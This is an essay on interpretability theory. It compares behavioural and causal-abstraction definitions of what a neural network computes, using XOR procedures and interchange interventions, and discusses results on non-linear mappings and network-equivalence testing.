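A system that works out parity from encrypted bits can have the same feature table as an ordinary network, and by the 2024 definition the two then compute the same thing. The main objection is that computing means following a procedure, which a table of answers leaves out. Geiger, Harding and Icard take this view in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They hold that a computational model needs parts that affect one another, such as the cells of a Turing machine's tape, so a formalism that only specifies functions by their values isn't a computational model.

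The objection also applies to roles. If the extra steps that produce parity are part of the computation, parity plays a different computational role from bit A.

### Moving the line between problem and procedure

Lampinen and colleagues treat the line between Marr's computational level (the problem a system solves) and his algorithmic level (the procedure it uses) as a convention. They don't think moving that line would fundamentally change their results or the implications. The measurements would indeed stay the same, but this argument is less convincing for the comparisons between networks.

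Lampinen and colleagues took the low similarity between networks with the same hard features as a warning that similar computations can have dissimilar representations. But if the definition of computation includes the procedure, two parity networks that use different procedures compute differently, and a low similarity score is correct. They also warned that different computations can have similar representations, and this holds under either definition. Networks with hard features had representations much like those of networks with only easy ones, even though the two kinds of network give different answers.

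If the procedure counts as part of the computation, the unequal shares of activity are also less surprising, because the features then have unequal roles.

### Two procedures for XOR

The two procedures for testing whether exactly one of two bits is 1 show on a small scale what a feature table leaves out. The first is

(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b).

The second is

(a AND NOT b) OR (NOT a AND b).

We can call the two procedures "not both" and "one alone". The first two intermediate columns below belong to "not both" and the next two to "one alone".

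| a, b | a OR b | a AND b | a AND NOT b | NOT a AND b | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The answers are the same in every row, so a and b have the same roles under both procedures. But the intermediate values group the inputs differently. "Not both" gives (0, 1) and (1, 0) the same pair of values, while "one alone" gives (0, 0) and (1, 1) the same pair. A researcher who recorded activity in the two networks would therefore see different patterns.

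The procedures also fail differently. If the unit for "a AND b" fails and always returns 0, the first network computes OR and is wrong only on (1, 1). If the unit for "a AND NOT b" fails in the same way, the second network is wrong only on (1, 0). We can't predict either failure from the feature table, because it describes only the intact network.

An intervention can tell the procedures apart without disabling any part of either network. If we run the "not both" network on (0, 0) but replace its value for "a OR b" with the value from (1, 1), it has a 1 for "a OR b" and a 0 for "a AND b". It therefore outputs 1, although the correct output for both inputs is 0. The same kind of replacement has no effect in the "one alone" network, because its intermediate values are 0 for both inputs.

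### Interchange interventions on shape and colour

Causal abstraction is a stricter account of computation than one based on input-output behaviour alone. On this account, a network follows an algorithm only if interventions on the network have the same effects as corresponding interventions on the algorithm. The main test is the interchange intervention, which replaces an internal value with its value from another input.

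Suppose a network must answer "yes" to red circles and "no" to everything else. It has two hidden units. Unit u is 1 if the object is red, unit v is 1 if it is a circle, and both are 0 otherwise. The network answers yes if u + v is greater than 1.5. The proposed algorithm has two variables, Red and Circle, and answers yes if both are true. To test whether u corresponds to Red, we would do the following:

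1. Run the network on a red square and record u, which is 1.
2. Run it on a blue circle, for which u is 0 and v is 1.
3. Replace u with the recorded 1 and let the network finish. Since u + v is now 2, it answers yes.
4. Make the same replacement in the algorithm. Red takes its value from the red square and Circle keeps its value from the blue circle, so the algorithm also answers yes.
5. Record a match, then repeat with other pairs of pictures.

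Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the two answers match. Four kinds of picture give 16 ordered pairs. The table shows what happens when we copy the right unit, the wrong unit, or a unit that has no effect on the output.

| Unit copied in place of Red | Matches out of 16 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Colour unit | 16 | 100% |
| Shape unit | 10 | 62.5% |
| Unused unit | 12 | 75% |

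The unused unit scores 75% because copying it leaves the network's original answer unchanged, and the algorithm often predicts that same answer. A score of 80% on this task would therefore be weak evidence.

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own unit. Let r be 1 for red and −1 for blue, and let c be 1 for a circle and −1 for a square. Suppose the two hidden units hold

h₁ = r + c and h₂ = r − c.

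A blue circle then has the activity (0, −2) and a red square has (0, 2). Copying h₁ from the red square changes nothing, and copying h₂ changes both colour and shape. To change only the colour, we calculate r = (h₁ + h₂)/2 and c = (h₁ − h₂)/2, copy r, and convert back to h₁ and h₂. This gives (2, 0), which is the activity for a red circle.

Distributed alignment search learns such a conversion. It intervenes on the network using many pairs of inputs and adjusts the conversion by gradient descent until the network's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible.

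### What implementing an algorithm requires

Geiger, Harding and Icard build their definition of implementation from the same two ingredients. First, a reversible mapping, which they call a translation, turns the network's activity into a new set of variables, as in the change from h₁ and h₂ to r and c. Then the new variables are sorted into groups, each group stands for one variable of the algorithm, and any left over are ignored. The network implements the algorithm if

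τ(Run(network after i)) = Run(algorithm after ω(i))

for every intervention i that has a counterpart in the algorithm. Here τ converts the state of the network into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω converts an intervention on one into an intervention on the other.

Their main example is a circuit that compares two bits, compares two others, and then checks whether the two comparisons agree. In a network built by hand for this task, two hidden units compute relu(x₁ − x₂) and relu(x₂ − x₁), where x₁ and x₂ are the first two bits. Both units are 0 if these bits are the same, and exactly one is 1 if they differ. The two units together represent the variable "same", but neither does alone. Earlier research on a network trained for a version of this task with more complex inputs found no such group of units, but did find such a group among the coordinates of the activations after rotating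 them.

How strict the definition is depends on which translations we allow. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a second circuit that compares the first two bits, computes the final answer directly from all four, and outputs a copy of that answer. It never compares the last two bits on their own. But those bits match exactly when the circuit's first comparison equals its final answer, so we can calculate the missing variable from those two values. With this translation, the second circuit implements the first circuit's algorithm.

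This may seem like cheating, because to imitate a change in the first comparison we have to replace that comparison and also change the rule that produces the final answer. Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge that many people would deny that the second circuit really uses the algorithm. But they are inclined to accept that it does, because with the translation we know exactly how to control the circuit in every case the algorithm describes.

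### Matching any network to any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under five assumptions, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for the task if we allow arbitrary reversible mappings within each layer.

| Assumption | What it means |
|---|---|
| Countable inputs | We could list the possible inputs, as we can with strings or digital images |
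| No merged inputs | In every layer, different inputs produce different activity |
| Reachable answers | In every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible answer |
| Compatible order | The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, for the algorithm's steps |
| Correct behaviour | The network solves the task |

The second and third assumptions help explain the result. If every input has its own pattern of activity, a complicated enough mapping can assign each pattern the values the algorithm has for that input. When an interchange intervention creates a new combination of values, the mapping can convert it into activity that leads to the predicted answer. In effect, the mapping is a lookup table made with full knowledge of the network. Sutter and colleagues compare it to an extreme form of overfitting.

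The assumptions don't always hold. A layer that contained only the two intermediate values of the "not both" procedure would merge (0, 1) and (1, 0), so no mapping could recover the values of "one alone" from it. But ordinary layers contain many real numbers and rarely merge inputs exactly. Sutter and colleagues prove that, if we ignore rounding, transformers with random starting weights almost certainly merge none. The 2024 networks for bit strings probably satisfy the assumptions too. If so, an unrestricted mapping could match the same network both to the procedure that sums all four parity bits and to the one that first combines them in pairs.

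Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn such mappings, because a proof that a mapping exists doesn't show that anyone can find it. They compared mappings that select individual neurons, linear mappings like rotations, and non-linear mappings in the form of reversible neural networks. One task was to decide whether two pairs of vectors were alike, meaning that the vectors matched in both pairs or in neither. For both algorithms that used comparisons, accuracy fell substantially in the third layer of the trained network with linear mappings, but was close to perfect in every layer with non-linear ones. The most complex mappings also reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights.

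The second task used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Given a sentence such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model has to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm chooses between the names by checking their order. Only the two larger models learned the task. Non-linear mappings still matched the algorithm to models of every size, with 100% accuracy when the models had random weights. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer mapping was almost perfect at every step tested, including before training. A linear mapping was close to perfect only once the model was fully trained.

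These models had not learned the task, so they violated the fifth assumption. The mapping must have supplied most of what was needed to produce the right answers. This is strong evidence that, if the mapping is powerful enough, high accuracy doesn't show that a network uses an algorithm.

The mappings did not always work well. A third algorithm for the comparison task, which copies the first vector before using it, stayed around 50% with all three kinds of mapping. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to their non-linear mapping having too little capacity, since further experiments suggested that the network did contain the information. The small Pythia models also matched less well after training than before, and a mapping for the name task had low accuracy on names that had not appeared in its training.

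### Replies to the result

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and keep their permissive definition of implementation. They argue that we usually want an explanation to predict what a system will do in new cases. Suppose a child can tell whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation, and we explain this by an algorithm that first compares the pictures within each pair. We then expect the child to succeed with pairs of arrows too. An elaborate mapping fitted to the old pictures gives us no reason to expect this. They therefore separate the claim that a network implements an algorithm from the claim that the algorithm explains its behaviour, and only the second requires a mapping that suits the way the network works and learns.

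The low accuracy on new names supports this reply. Their claim that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn the required mappings is less well supported, because in the experiments it held only for the algorithm that copies the first vector. For the other algorithms, the reversible networks usually succeeded.

A different response is to allow only linear mappings. Sutter and colleagues consider this reasonable if there is independent evidence that the network stores the relevant variables linearly. In their experiments, accuracy with linear mappings followed the language model's performance more closely than accuracy with non-linear ones. They say this makes the linear assumption intuitively attractive, but they cannot give a formal argument for it. Without this restriction, researchers have to weigh a mapping's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no agreed way to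 do so. The same question was never settled for decoders, where a complex decoder may compute the variable itself.

Linear mappings can also leave the procedure undecided. Suppose a layer contains the two bits a and b, along with p = a OR b and q = a AND b, and the network answers 1 if p − q is greater than 0.5. Copying p or q from one input to another always gives the answer that the "not both" procedure predicts. Now define

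r = a − q, s = b − q and t = p − a − b + q.

For every input, r equals "a AND NOT b", s equals "NOT a AND b", and t is 0. We can describe the whole layer with r, s, q and t, because the change of variables is linear and reversible. Since p − q = r + s + t, the network outputs 1 if r + s + t is greater than 0.5. Copying r or s therefore always gives the output that the "one alone" procedure predicts, and the network passes both tests perfectly. If we allowed only individual units, "not both" would be the only match, but that restriction would exclude the many trained networks that spread a variable over several units.

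### What the result means for each definition

Without limits on the mapping, causal abstraction adds almost nothing to the feature table. Any network that implements an algorithm has the same input-output table as the algorithm. By the theorem, any network that has the same input-output table and meets the other four assumptions also implements the algorithm.

Causal abstraction becomes stricter if we limit the mappings it allows, and for many purposes we should. Someone who wants to repair a network or predict how it will fail needs to know which intermediate values it uses. But the claim that a network implements a particular algorithm then depends on an assumption about how networks store information, so researchers who make different assumptions may assign different algorithms to the same network.

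The behavioural definition needs no such assumption. By this definition, an untrained language model doesn't compute which name comes next, because it gives the wrong answers, however well a mapping can match its activity to an algorithm. But the definition can't distinguish the two procedures for XOR. It is enough for stating what a network does and comparing what two features contribute to its answers, but not for the stronger claim that the network reaches those answers in a particular way.

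Causal abstraction is also more compatible with equal roles than the original objection suggests. Suppose a network's last hidden layer holds the fully computed values of A and parity, and copying either value from a run on one input into a run on another changes only the corresponding answer. The two variables then contribute in the same way from that layer on. Someone who thinks the procedure matters can accept this and still maintain that the earlier steps differ.

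### Does a representation have to be used?

The definition of a representation raises a similar question. Lampinen and colleagues count any activity that a feature's value predicts as part of that feature's representation. They contrast this with the philosopher Rosa Cao's *Putting representations to use* (2022), which they cite for the view that a representation must also play a causal role in the system's behaviour. They used the looser definition because it saved them from verifying causes throughout training.

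For Geiger, Harding and Icard, part of a system represents a property in a task if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to do the task, and the part can misrepresent the property. In a network trained only on colour, activity that carries information about shape meets the first condition but probably not the second. When transformers learned features one at a time, the activity linked to a feature often grew before the network had any reason to output it. The network already represented the feature at that point if carrying information is enough, but if the network must also use the information, it did so only if that activity contributed to some other answer.

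If a network must use a feature for it to count as represented, the measured variance is weaker evidence of how strongly the feature is represented. The steering test covered only one network, which processed bit strings, so part of the variance that Lampinen and colleagues report for the transformers and image networks may come from activity that those networks never use. This affects claims about how strongly a network represents a feature, but not claims about what it computes, because the 2024 definition of computation doesn't mention representations.

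The condition about misrepresentation raises the same problem as the network that labelled red triangles as circles. A network might follow the comparison algorithm except that it treats one pair of different pictures as the same. We can say either that it misrepresents that pair or that it correctly implements a slightly different algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that we may prefer the first description because it is simpler, or because the larger system treats the answer as an error and tends to correct it. Even if we examine a network's internal variables, we still have to decide what the network is supposed to do.

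### Variables that name no property of the input

Some internal variables may affect the output without corresponding to any feature of the input. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team writing in a personal capacity, gives the example of a loop counter, which a program needs to track how many times it has repeated a step. The counter has a clear role, but it is hard to understand from the program's inputs and outputs alone.

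The usual methods could miss a unit that affects the computation. Suppose a network repeats one step in each of six layers, and a unit counts the repetitions. In the third layer, this unit is 3 for every input, so it adds nothing to the variance and no decoder can learn anything from it. An interchange intervention between inputs has no effect either, because it replaces a 3 with another 3. But if we set the unit to 6, the network stops early and may give a different answer.

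The counter is formally a function of the input that always returns 3, but it isn't a task-relevant property of the input. It therefore isn't a feature in the 2024 sense and has no computational role under that definition. An algorithm in causal abstraction can include a counter as a variable, but researchers could find it only with interventions that go beyond copying values from the same layer. The essay doesn't report such a counter in a language model. It argues only that we have no reason to rule one out, unless a single pass through a transformer is limited to shallow computations.

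It argues against the idea that a complete list of a network's simple features would fully describe the network. Part of the argument is that a variable's meaning depends on its use. In small Pythia models, for example, some dictionary entries seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural while the model processed certain clauses, but the texts that most strongly activated those entries suggested something more specific. A longer list of features would not tell us which description applied in a given sentence.

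The essay also supports a behavioural definition by pointing out that a system can follow a rule without storing it anywhere. A chess program might move its knights correctly because of many separate heuristics, none of which contains the rule. Similarly, AlphaZero, which chooses moves using deep search, may choose one move over another without any internal variable that contains the reasons. A behavioural definition allows us to say that the first program computes which knight moves are legal, whereas a definition that required an explicit internal variable for everything a system computes would not.

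### When two mechanistic interpretations are equivalent

If one network can match several algorithms, comparing two networks by naming an algorithm for each is unreliable. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to compare networks without naming their algorithms. Its principle is that two interpretations are equivalent if the same networks implement both.

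Nobody can list all the networks that implement an interpretation, so their test, called Congruity, uses a sample. For each of two networks, it creates a variant by changing parts that don't affect the task. It then measures how well a linear mapping can convert one network's activity into another's, and checks whether each network is at least as close to its own variant as to the other network. Each round adds 0, 1 or 2 to a total, depending on how many of the two networks are. If m is the average per round,

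congruity = 1 − |m − 1|.

If both networks are always closer to their own variants, m is 2 and the congruity is 0. If they are closer to their own variants only half the time, m is 1 and the congruity is 1, which suggests that the networks share an interpretation.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on a task with known procedures, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote four procedures that sort the list and two that count, then produced 100 transformers for each. All 600 were at least 96% accurate, so they would look nearly identical in the feature table. Congruity was high between networks with the same procedure, averaged 0.43 between different sorting procedures, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting. The score therefore also reflected how closely related the procedures were.

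Sun and Toneva then tested GPT-2 and Pythia models on completing a sentence with the right name, a task for which earlier studies had found different circuits in the two families. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Two Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and the researchers could not fully explain why. These results are encouraging, but the evidence about the language models' procedures comes from other interpretability research, so it is less certain than in the task where the procedures were known.

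The test's result also depends on which layers it compares. A layer that contains a, b, "a OR b" and "a AND b" can be converted linearly into one that contains a, b, "a but not b" and "b but not a", and back again. A linear comparison of those layers would find the two XOR networks identical. If the layers contained only the intermediate values, without a and b, neither could be converted into the other.

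Sun and Toneva define the compression of an interpretation as the greatest distance between any two networks that implement it. At one extreme, an interpretation specifies every part of a network and allows only one way to match them, so only one set of weights implements it and the compression is zero. At the other, it specifies only the answers, so every network with those answers implements it and the compression is as large as possible. The 2024 definition of computation is at this second extreme. Where a description in terms of intermediate values, such as "a OR b", lies between the two depends on the mappings we allow. If we allow all of them, the result of Sutter and colleagues also applies, and the description is at the same extreme as the feature table.
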